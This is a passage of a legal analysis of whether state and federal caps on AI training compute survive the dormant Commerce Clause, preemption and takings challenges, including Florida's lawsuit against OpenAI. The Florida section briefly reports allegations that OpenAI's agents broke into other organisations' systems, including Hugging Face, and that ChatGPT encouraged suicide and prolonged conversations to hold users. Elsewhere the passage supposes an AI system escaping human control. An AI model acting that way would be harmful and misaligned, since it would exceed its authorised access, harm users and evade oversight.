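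The groups conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farmers alike. They argued instead that courts should almost automatically strike down a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. The groups relied on *Baldwin* and two later cases about beer and liquor, but Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that those cases concerned states that had tried to cancel the price advantages of producers or consumers elsewhere. He added that nearly every state law affects people beyond the state's borders, so the proposed rule would threaten many ordinary laws. A company that chooses to sell in several states must normally follow the laws of each.

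Like Proposition 12, version (b) applies to a sale inside the state and depends on how the product was made elsewhere. A developer in Texas could still complete the trillion-parameter run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and sell the model in 49 states. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the American Innovators Network, which represents technology startups, and these have a commercial interest in avoiding state rules. The memo still advises that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. That description covers both versions of the cap.

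Version (a) could still reach too far if it did not say how to count a run that uses data centers in several states. If a developer performed 0.3 × 10^27 operations inside the state and 0.9 × 10^27 outside it, a state that counted them all would be punishing work done mostly elsewhere. A careful drafter would count only operations performed inside the state. The developer could then evade the limit by splitting the run across the border, but the state would be regulating only its own territory.

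### The territorial limits that remain

The Court left limits on how far a state's power extends. Gorsuch noted that some of these limits come from other parts of the Constitution, including the guarantee of due process. In a footnote he discussed *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), about an Illinois law that could block takeover offers made to shareholders in other states. He suggested that such a law may really test "the territorial limits of state authority under the Constitution's horizontal separation of powers". That phrase refers to the division of authority among the states, as opposed to between the states and the federal government.

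The footnote does not specify where the limit lies or how a court should find it. *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine* (Dynar, 2023), written for a litigation group within days of the decision, treats the justices' opinions as a guide for future lawsuits. Arnold & Porter think a law is most at risk if it directly regulates out-of-state conduct that has little effect within the state. Their example is a North Dakota law that governs how companies develop AI anywhere, on the ground that the state wants AI to be safe.

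The example cap would have this problem if the state forbade companies based there to train above the limit anywhere. California once required its residents to pay artists a royalty when they resold a work of art, even if the sale took place in New York. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the rule for sales outside California. *Ross* has narrowed that decision's reasoning, but a judge could probably reach the same result under the principle in the footnote. The state would have a better argument than California did if it could show that a disaster in a data center outside the state would also harm its own residents.

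Some lower courts still strike down laws that control transactions in other states. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law that regulated the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states. It held that a state may not set the price of a sale that takes place entirely outside its borders, even if the law does not discriminate. Version (b) does not set prices or regulate sales in other states, so the decision would not help its challengers much.

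Models with downloadable weights are a harder case. Someone in the state could download a large model from an Oregon developer's website, even if the developer has no customers in the state and never sought any. If posting a model online counted as "offering" it, the developer could comply only by withdrawing it from everyone. The statute should therefore apply to a company that provides a model to customers in the state, and require reasonable steps to block local downloads rather than require that every download be blocked.

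### How the justices divided over costs and benefits

A law that neither discriminates nor controls conduct elsewhere can still fail a balancing test. Bruce Church, a farming company, grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them across the border in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit was grown there. To comply, the company would have had to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that an even-handed law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

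The farm groups in *Ross* lost under this test too, but no majority agreed on why. To win, they needed justices who believed both that the groups had alleged a substantial burden and that a court could weigh it against Proposition 12's benefits. Barnett and Blackman's *Constitutional Law* (2023) includes edited versions of the justices' opinions.

| Justices | Had the farmers alleged a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? |
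|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices thought the burden was substantial, and six thought that courts could do the weighing. Only four believed both, so the farmers lost.

Writers on state AI laws often miss how the justices divided. Both Arnold & Porter and Perault and Ramaswamy say the Court found the burden too small to matter, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. They also describe Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett as ready to abandon *Pike*, although Barrett wrote separately that a law still fails the test if its burden clearly exceeds its benefits and a court can compare the two.

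A majority did agree that courts usually use *Pike* either to expose hidden protectionism or to stop states from obstructing trucks and trains. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), for example, Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver could not use the same equipment in both states. Gorsuch refused to treat pork the same way, writing that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." Developers would compare models to trucks because customers reach the models over the internet, which carries interstate trade.

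The comparison is also weak for a compute limit, because two states with different limits would not impose contradictory requirements on developers. If one state set the limit at 10^27 FLOP and another at 10^26, a model that met the lower limit would be lawful in both. Developers could still object that the strictest state would decide what people in other states may buy.

### A comparison with invented figures

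Suppose a state of 10 million people enacts version (b), and four developers sell models above the limit. All figures here are invented. Each developer could spend $300 million to train a separate, smaller model for the state, or withdraw its large model and lose $200 million in profit. All four would withdraw, losing $800 million in total. Out-of-state businesses with branches in the state would spend another $200 million running two sets of software, bringing the total cost to $1 billion.

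The state fears a disaster that would kill 1 percent of its residents, or 100,000 people. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, preventing the disaster is worth $1 trillion. The cap's expected benefit is that sum multiplied by the amount by which the cap reduces the chance of disaster:

- a reduction of 1 in 100 is worth $10 billion, ten times the cost;
- a reduction of 1 in 1,000 is worth $1 billion, the same as the cost;
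- a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $10 million, a hundredth of the cost.

The cap's benefits far outweigh its burdens on the first assumption and fall far short of them on the last. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these assumptions, and AI researchers would testify for both sides. A judge who picked a figure would in effect be deciding whether advanced AI is dangerous.

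The cost side is disputed too. Under the reasoning in *Exxon*, the $800 million in lost profit may not count, because developers of smaller models would pick up many of the sales and trade among the states would continue, leaving a burden of $200 million. Chief Justice John Roberts would look beyond the cost of compliance to the effect on the national market. If the state was so large that developers abandoned their biggest training runs, he might count what customers everywhere lost. Judges who agreed on every fact could still reach estimates of the burden that differ by a factor of ten or more.

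In *Ross*, Gorsuch also raised a more basic objection. Californians had voted partly for moral reasons, and he saw no neutral way to weigh cruelty to animals against dollars. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that courts often weigh unlike things, although they should do so cautiously. Safety is easier to express in money than cruelty, since government agencies routinely put a value on lives saved. A court could therefore, in principle, compare a training cap's safety benefits with its economic burden, but the result would still depend on the unknown probability of the harm the cap is meant to prevent.

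That difference could matter to Barrett's vote. She thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden and ruled against them only because the benefits were moral. If a state defended its cap purely by counting lives saved, she might be persuaded that a court could weigh the benefits against the burden. Five justices would then vote to let the challenge go ahead, if the others voted as they did in *Ross*. The state would be safer if it also argued that its residents did not want to pay for a technology they considered reckless. If the challenge did go ahead, the challengers would still have to prove a clearly excessive burden, which Arnold & Porter acknowledge courts rarely found even before *Ross*.

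The state's case is weakest on whether its law would prevent harm. Banning the sale of a large model in one state does not stop a company from training it, and an AI system that escaped human control in Nevada could harm people in a state where nobody was allowed to buy it. Version (a) has the same problem, because a developer can move the training run across the border. California could argue that losing its customers would make some runs unprofitable, but a state as small as Vermont could not. A small state would do better to stress dangers that depend on local access, such as residents using a powerful model to attack the state's hospitals or water systems.

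Version (a) should survive *Pike* fairly easily, because developers can train elsewhere and the companies it hurts most can vote or lobby in the state. Version (b) will probably survive too, though a challenger with good evidence of harm to the national market might reach trial.

### The critics' case

Opponents of state AI laws argue that *Ross* fits pork much better than software. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California and leave the rest as they are. Kevin Frazier, a legal researcher at the University of Texas, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that a developer cannot train a leading model separately for one state. Training takes months and produces one model for everyone, so one state's rules for training become the rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote in that state.

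He finds evidence of this ambition in legislators' statements. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act said it would keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world" safe. The Regulatory Review essay treats such statements as admissions that a state is trying to govern beyond its borders, and argues that states do not take over Congress's job when Congress fails to act. The quotation would also help challengers in a *Pike* case, because the test counts local benefits.

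Perault and Ramaswamy add that small companies have the fewest ways to avoid the cost. They cannot easily block users in one state or pass the expense on to customers, and an open-source developer may not know who is using its model. These complaints apply more to rules about testing and paperwork than to the example cap. The cap would not restrict the models a start-up trains itself if it cannot afford a run above 10^27 FLOP. Version (b) could still hurt the start-up if it had built its product on a larger company's model and lost access to that model in the state.

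In *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether a state could ban fruit picked by immigrants in the country unlawfully, or goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. His broader worry was that if each large state used its market to impose its moral views on the others, states could end up using trade restrictions to fight political disputes. A training cap passed by California might prompt Texas to ban models trained under California's safety rules.

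The most ambitious theory comes from *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a paper published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Frazier argues that the Constitution forbids three kinds of state law: those that close off access to national markets, those that fragment regulation of a subject that needs one national rule, and those that hinder federal initiatives. He builds the theory on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland, but officials in Washington State refused him a permit because they thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, found that the state's main purpose was to prevent competition rather than to make its roads safer. He added that the refusal defeated Congress's purpose in helping to pay for the highway.

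Frazier argues that *Ross* left this principle intact because the justices doubted only their ability to balance moral benefits against economic costs. He offers his paper as a starting point for debate and accepts that others may reorder or complicate the doctrine. No court appears to have adopted it under that name.

*Buck* is a poor precedent against the example cap in any case. Washington State decided who could use its roads by asking whether the public needed another competitor. Version (b) lets any company sell in the state and restricts only the kind of model it sells. The national uniformity argument is stronger, but Gorsuch answered it in *Ross* by telling the farmers to take their case to Congress, which can override state laws. He also warned that a looser test would endanger state bans on horsemeat, fireworks and plastic bags, which also close state markets. Only Thomas and Barrett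 joined those parts of his opinion.

Judges have heard similar claims about the internet. In *American Library Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge blocked a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online, partly because she thought the internet, like the railroads, needed consistent national rules. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes answered in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001) that state laws have always affected outsiders, and that websites could increasingly find out where their users were. Their second point is now easier to defend. Arnold & Porter think a *Pike* claim is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can block users by location. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality when the Commerce Department issued its June order, but a customer's internet and billing addresses usually reveal which state they are in.

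Frazier's point about training is correct, but it distinguishes models from pork less sharply than he suggests. Version (b) does not require a developer to train a special model for one state, because the developer can offer an older or smaller model there, or leave. The farmers in *Ross* also said they could not easily separate their products, because different cuts from the same pig end up in different states. That argument persuaded the four dissenters that the burden was substantial, but even they did not think it made the law automatically invalid.

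### Florida's request for an order against OpenAI

The closest current test of a state's power to stop AI development is a lawsuit rather than a statute. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence, foster addiction in teenagers and collect data from young children.

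All ten claims rest on state law. Four allege violations of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair business practices, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The state asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders against the practices it described. It did not expressly ask the court to stop OpenAI from building new models.

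OpenAI moved Florida's negligence suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

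The state won that dispute in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge found no jurisdiction over the consumer protection claims, even though they rely partly on violations of a federal law. The judge also found that federal law had not taken over the subject so completely as to turn Florida's claims into federal ones. The ruling returned the case to state court without deciding whether Florida was right.

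On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. Florida cited several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

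The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Altman had publicly supported slowing AI development, and Florida argued that the company's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause helps Florida argue that an order would place little burden on the company, but OpenAI could answer that it does not need an order to do what it is already doing. A company spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

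Florida's request is broader than version (b) in one respect. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the complaint does not allege that it trains models in Florida, so an order against developing new models would govern work in other states, even on a model that OpenAI never meant to offer to Floridians. The limits on a state's territorial power apply to its judges as well as its legislature. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), which Gorsuch cited in *Ross*, the Supreme Court said Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change its lawful conduct in other states.

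The judge could avoid most of this difficulty by forbidding OpenAI to offer new models in Florida until an independent body had approved their safeguards. OpenAI could keep developing models elsewhere and decide whether Florida's market was worth the trouble, much as a pork producer can decide about California. That order would also better fit the complaint, which concerns what OpenAI sold and said to people in Florida. Florida would still have to connect those past sales with the danger from models that do not exist yet.

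No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026. An injunction would depend on evidence of OpenAI's conduct and would not bind other developers, so Florida would need a statute to stop OpenAI's competitors from training the same models. A legislature can cap every company's training without showing that any of them has broken the law.

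## State caps and federal preemption

Congress can still displace, or preempt, a state cap that survives a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, because the Supremacy Clause ranks valid federal law above state law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to preempt state rules on AI development. Members of Congress have proposed several that would, and the Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without legislation.

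### Three kinds of preemption

In express preemption, Congress says in the statute which state laws it is displacing. A federal law barring states from limiting the computation used in AI training would displace both versions of the example state cap. Vaguer wording would leave more room for dispute. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) compares phrases from earlier statutes. A clause that displaces state laws "relating to" a subject covers any law with a connection to it, while the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email, displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate its subject.

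When a federal statute's wording is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override a state's traditional power to protect health and safety. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) notes that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption clauses. The Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it does not, so a state defending a cap should not rely on it.

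Conflict preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Federal law overrides a state law if nobody can obey both at the same time, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The first kind of conflict, called impossibility, is rare. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California turned away avocados with less than 8 percent oil, including some that met federal standards for maturity. The Court found no impossibility, because Florida growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it satisfied both rules.

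It is harder to predict when a court will find that a state law obstructs a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda for not fitting an airbag in a 1987 car. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices and phase them in, so the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat the federal plan.

Suppose Congress enacted the example federal cap of 10^27 FLOP and a state set its own limit at 10^26. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 could obey both laws by making the run smaller. To challenge the state limit, it would have to argue, as Honda did, that Congress had chosen its cap as a balance and wanted developers to be free to train up to it. That argument would be strong if Congress described such a balance in its findings, and weak if it described 10^27 only as a point beyond which training was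 too dangerous. A state limit equal to the federal cap would rarely obstruct Congress's purpose.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add their own rules. Nuclear power is the most useful comparison. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But it let California block new plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reason was economic. A plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down.

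If Congress gave a federal agency the same exclusive control over AI safety, a state could no longer defend its cap as protection against a loss of human control. The state might instead claim that it wanted to hold down electricity prices, but that would be hard to believe if the cap were measured in FLOP rather than megawatts. Federal law currently has no comparable system for AI training, so challengers have only weak arguments for conflict or field preemption.

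### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the ban, explain that the bill spared laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. It also spared requirements that applied equally to comparable systems without AI. The example state cap fits neither exception, so both versions would have been unenforceable until 2035.

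Under the Senate version, a state that took a share of certain funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband program, would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years, according to Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Senators discussed cutting the period to five years, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but it did not become law.

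The moratorium raised a constitutional problem of its own, because it would have restrained the states without setting any federal rules for AI companies. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize betting on sports. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. A valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's powers and be best read as regulating private parties.

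Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a moratorium on state AI laws would fail this test. Jared Riggs disagreed on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, and he is probably right. In *Murphy*, the Court itself approved the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services. The Court explained that although the act is worded as an order to states, it in effect gives airlines a federal right to compete free of state rules. A moratorium would give AI developers a similar right, whereas the gambling law gave private parties no such freedom.

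Past practice also favors Congress. Frazier and Thierer point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped certain state taxes on internet access and electronic commerce without replacing them with federal taxes. A cautious drafter could still avoid most of the dispute by writing the clause as a right for developers instead of a command to states.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes these as laws "specifically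 targeting the development of AI models", but a court would start with the bill's own words.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, and gave training as an example. Version (a) of the example state cap, which bans training above 10^27 FLOP inside the state, would therefore have become unenforceable on any plausible reading of the draft.

It is less clear whether the draft would preempt version (b), which bans offering a model in the state if training exceeded the limit anywhere. The draft spared state laws on activities after deployment, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists "offering" among those activities. A state would argue that version (b) regulates only offering.

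Bullock expects courts to look past such labels. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's rules for pigs that arrive at a slaughterhouse unable to walk. Federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that federal law also preempted California's ban on selling meat from these pigs, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Otherwise, any state could have evaded that bar by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

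Version (b) has the same structure, since a model is unlawful only because of how much computation went into training it. The state could answer that the federal meat law had no exception for sales, whereas the draft expressly protected laws on offering a model, and that a developer could comply by offering an older model. A court would probably have sided with the developer, because otherwise a state could have undone the three-year pause with any sales ban tied to training. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, *Ross* lets a state close its market to a product because of how it was made elsewhere, but Congress can take that power away.

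The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and leading Republicans criticized it too. Bullock considered it the best federal AI safety framework yet introduced, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. He was mainly concerned that the clause would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks grew. A state cap on training would be one such law.

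The sponsors never introduced the full draft, but on July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) last recorded its status. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. A limit on training compute falls outside all three, so the express preemption clause would not cover either version of the state cap.

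If the FRONTIER Act became law, developers could still argue that it preempted a state cap by implication. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers would say that Congress had chosen short, specific orders over flat bans. But the bill makes those orders the exclusive means for any "federal actor" to restrict a model on that ground, and that term does not cover states.

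On November 19 Trahan proposed a revision that goes further in the states' favor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes it as "floor preemption", which would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so this version has better prospects there than the June draft had. A state FLOP limit would be easy to defend as more protective than a federal law without one. Courts would find it harder to compare a state's flat limit with a federal license that allowed larger runs under close inspection.

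### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress to act. The order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The task force may argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful.

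The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and made states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. It called for White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

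The order told those advisers not to recommend displacing state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits. A state could cite that instruction in defense of version (a), but it would help only slightly, because it limits only what the advisers may recommend. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 said that states should not regulate AI development.

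A president's policy does not displace state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to make the international court's decision binding on the states. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not preempt state law.

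An order can still tell federal lawyers to sue, but they need a legal theory that doesn't depend on it. Notice & Comment questions whether the Justice Department should be able to bring some dormant Commerce Clause cases. Businesses that lose money under a state law usually bring such cases. The Constitution gives power over interstate commerce to Congress, and the Senate had just rejected a moratorium almost unanimously. Letting the president challenge the same state laws in these suits would shift power from Congress to the White House. A developer could bring the same claim itself, so this objection would affect who sues more than whether a cap survives.

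### What the federal campaign has achieved

The clearest target so far has been Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating against people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based mainly on notices. The case therefore left no precedent, and a ruling on duties to prevent discrimination would have had little bearing on a limit on training. The department has also filed in a separate case, *xAI v. Ellison*.

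On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the proposal, a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", in this case the federal ban on businesses deceiving consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

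An agency can sometimes displace state law through a binding regulation if Congress gave it power over the subject. A policy statement only states the agency's view, and courts owe it little deference. Even if judges accepted the FTC's theory, it would not apply to the example state cap, which limits how much computation a developer uses and does not require a model to output anything false.

The threat to funding has had more effect than the lawsuits in at least one state. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills because they worried about losing broadband money, although the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the laws it objected to. Other states carried on, and by June legislators around the country had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to ABC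 News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), which also reports that the White House had given no sign of withholding money.

### Foreign affairs and export controls

Developers could also draw on the March framework to argue that a state cap interferes with the country's competition with China, a matter for the federal government. The framework, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.

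Challengers to a state cap would begin with *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them depending on how Burma's government behaved. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law because it weakened the president's bargaining position. Even if he had lifted the federal sanctions, companies would still have faced a penalty in Massachusetts.

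The nearest equivalent for AI is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch decide which technologies may be exported. But a state that stops a training run is not exporting anything, and the president can still permit or forbid the export of any existing model. A court would probably reject the argument, which developers could make, that the state has left the country with fewer advanced models to trade or withhold. The same reasoning would prevent a state from closing a chip factory for polluting a river.

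*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) goes further, because the Court relied on presidential agreements instead of a statute. California required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid money. The president had negotiated agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favored voluntary settlements. The Court held 5–4 that California's law was preempted, even though the agreements did not mention preemption.

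In *Medellín*, however, the Court described such cases as a narrow group based on presidents' long practice of settling claims against foreign countries. Presidents have no comparable practice of deciding how much computation an American company may use. The argument would be stronger if the United States agreed with China to allow training up to a shared ceiling under joint inspection, and a state then set a lower one. Even then, a treaty or a statute carrying out the agreement would be a much safer basis for preemption than the president's signature alone.

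A state can lower the risk by treating every country alike. Version (b) bans a model trained with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP whether the run took place in Ohio, Paris or Shenzhen. If it banned only Chinese models, the state would repeat Massachusetts's mistake of making its own foreign policy.

### How a federal cap could treat stricter state caps

The federal example cap has no clause about state law, so courts would have to infer what Congress wanted. Congress could settle the matter in a sentence. To leave stricter state caps standing, it might write:

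> Nothing in this Act prevents a State from setting a lower limit on the computation used to train an AI model in that State, or from prohibiting the offer in that State of a model trained above that lower limit, wherever the training took place.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends similar language for a federal pause on data centers. Under this clause, a state could set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, and the developer with the 5 × 10^26 run would have to shrink it or train in another state. The clause's final words matter for version (b) because courts require Congress to be unmistakably clear when it permits states to burden interstate commerce in ways they otherwise could not. A clause that mentioned only "stricter state laws" might leave version (b) open to a *Pike* challenge.

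A clause preserving state law may not remove every risk of preemption. The statute in *Geier* also preserved some state-law claims, and the Court still found a conflict. Drafters could remove most of the remaining risk by adding that Congress intends 10^27 as a maximum and that a lower state limit does not obstruct the Act.

To displace stricter state caps, Congress might write:

> Until the end of 2029, a person may train an AI model with up to 10^27 FLOP, and may offer that model, free of any State or local limit on the computation used in training.

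This clause gives developers a right, as *Murphy* requires, and its last part stops a state from using a sales ban to impose a limit it could not impose directly. The 10^26 limit would no longer apply to training or sales. The state could still enforce a limit of exactly 10^27 with its own inspectors and penalties, because the federal right stops at that figure. That could matter if a later administration lost interest in enforcing the federal cap. If Congress wanted only federal officials to enforce the limit, the clause would have to forbid state limits at any level.

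### States that have limited themselves

Some constraints on state caps come from state law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute". Its statute requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is essentially strict scrutiny, and a challenger in Montana could demand it without proving that training is speech.

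The statute is a weaker obstacle to a cap than it sounds, because a legislature cannot bind its successors. If Montana later enacted version (a), judges would try to read the two laws together, but the newer and more specific one would normally prevail where they conflicted. A careful drafter would state in the law that the cap applies despite the right to compute. The right has more force against cities, counties and state agencies, which cannot repeal it. A county that used its zoning powers to ban large training runs would have to show that nothing narrower would work.

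The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published a model right-to-compute act, and Ohio legislators have introduced a similar bill. New Hampshire lawmakers proposed adding such a right to the state constitution. An amendment would be a much more serious barrier to caps than a statute, because the legislature could not change it without the voters' approval.

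Neither kind of law protects a developer outside the state that passed it. A Montana company that trained a model above 10^27 FLOP could not rely on Montana's statute to sell the model in a state with version (b). The statute would not exempt the company from the federal example cap either, because under the Supremacy Clause federal law overrides conflicting state permissions as well as state bans.

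## Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A developer could argue that the federal example cap takes its property by stopping it from using its chips and data centers as it planned. This argument doesn't depend on free speech or the limits of Congress's power.

A developer that wins a takings case normally gets money while the law stays in force, whereas winning a free-speech case stops the law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners to let the public visit old graveyards on their land. The Supreme Court said that judges should not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer could bring such a suit in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States.

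If ten developers each won $10 billion in compensation, Congress might repeal the cap to avoid owing more. The government would still have to pay for the time the cap had applied, because *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) requires compensation for a temporary taking.

Courts occasionally strike down a law that takes property without providing a way to compensate the owner. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) identifies only one case in which a court threw out a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In that case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients and had no procedure for compensating them. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a claims procedure into the cap. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984),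 the Supreme Court approved a system that required pesticide makers to go through arbitration before going to court.

### Which losses count

The Takings Clause clearly protects land, buildings and chips. Whether it protects model weights is less clear. Musser explains that copyright does not cover weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author. Only a few AI inventions can be patented, and it is doubtful whether the Takings Clause protects patents. But the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that trade secrets are property, and weights can qualify as long as the developer keeps them secret. A company that publishes its weights gives up that protection and would have a much weaker claim.

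The federal example cap leaves a developer's existing weights and secret methods alone. The developer mainly loses the profit from a model it has not built, and the law gives expected profits little protection. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" on which to rest a takings claim. The Court later said that a company's assets are property but the activity of doing business is not.

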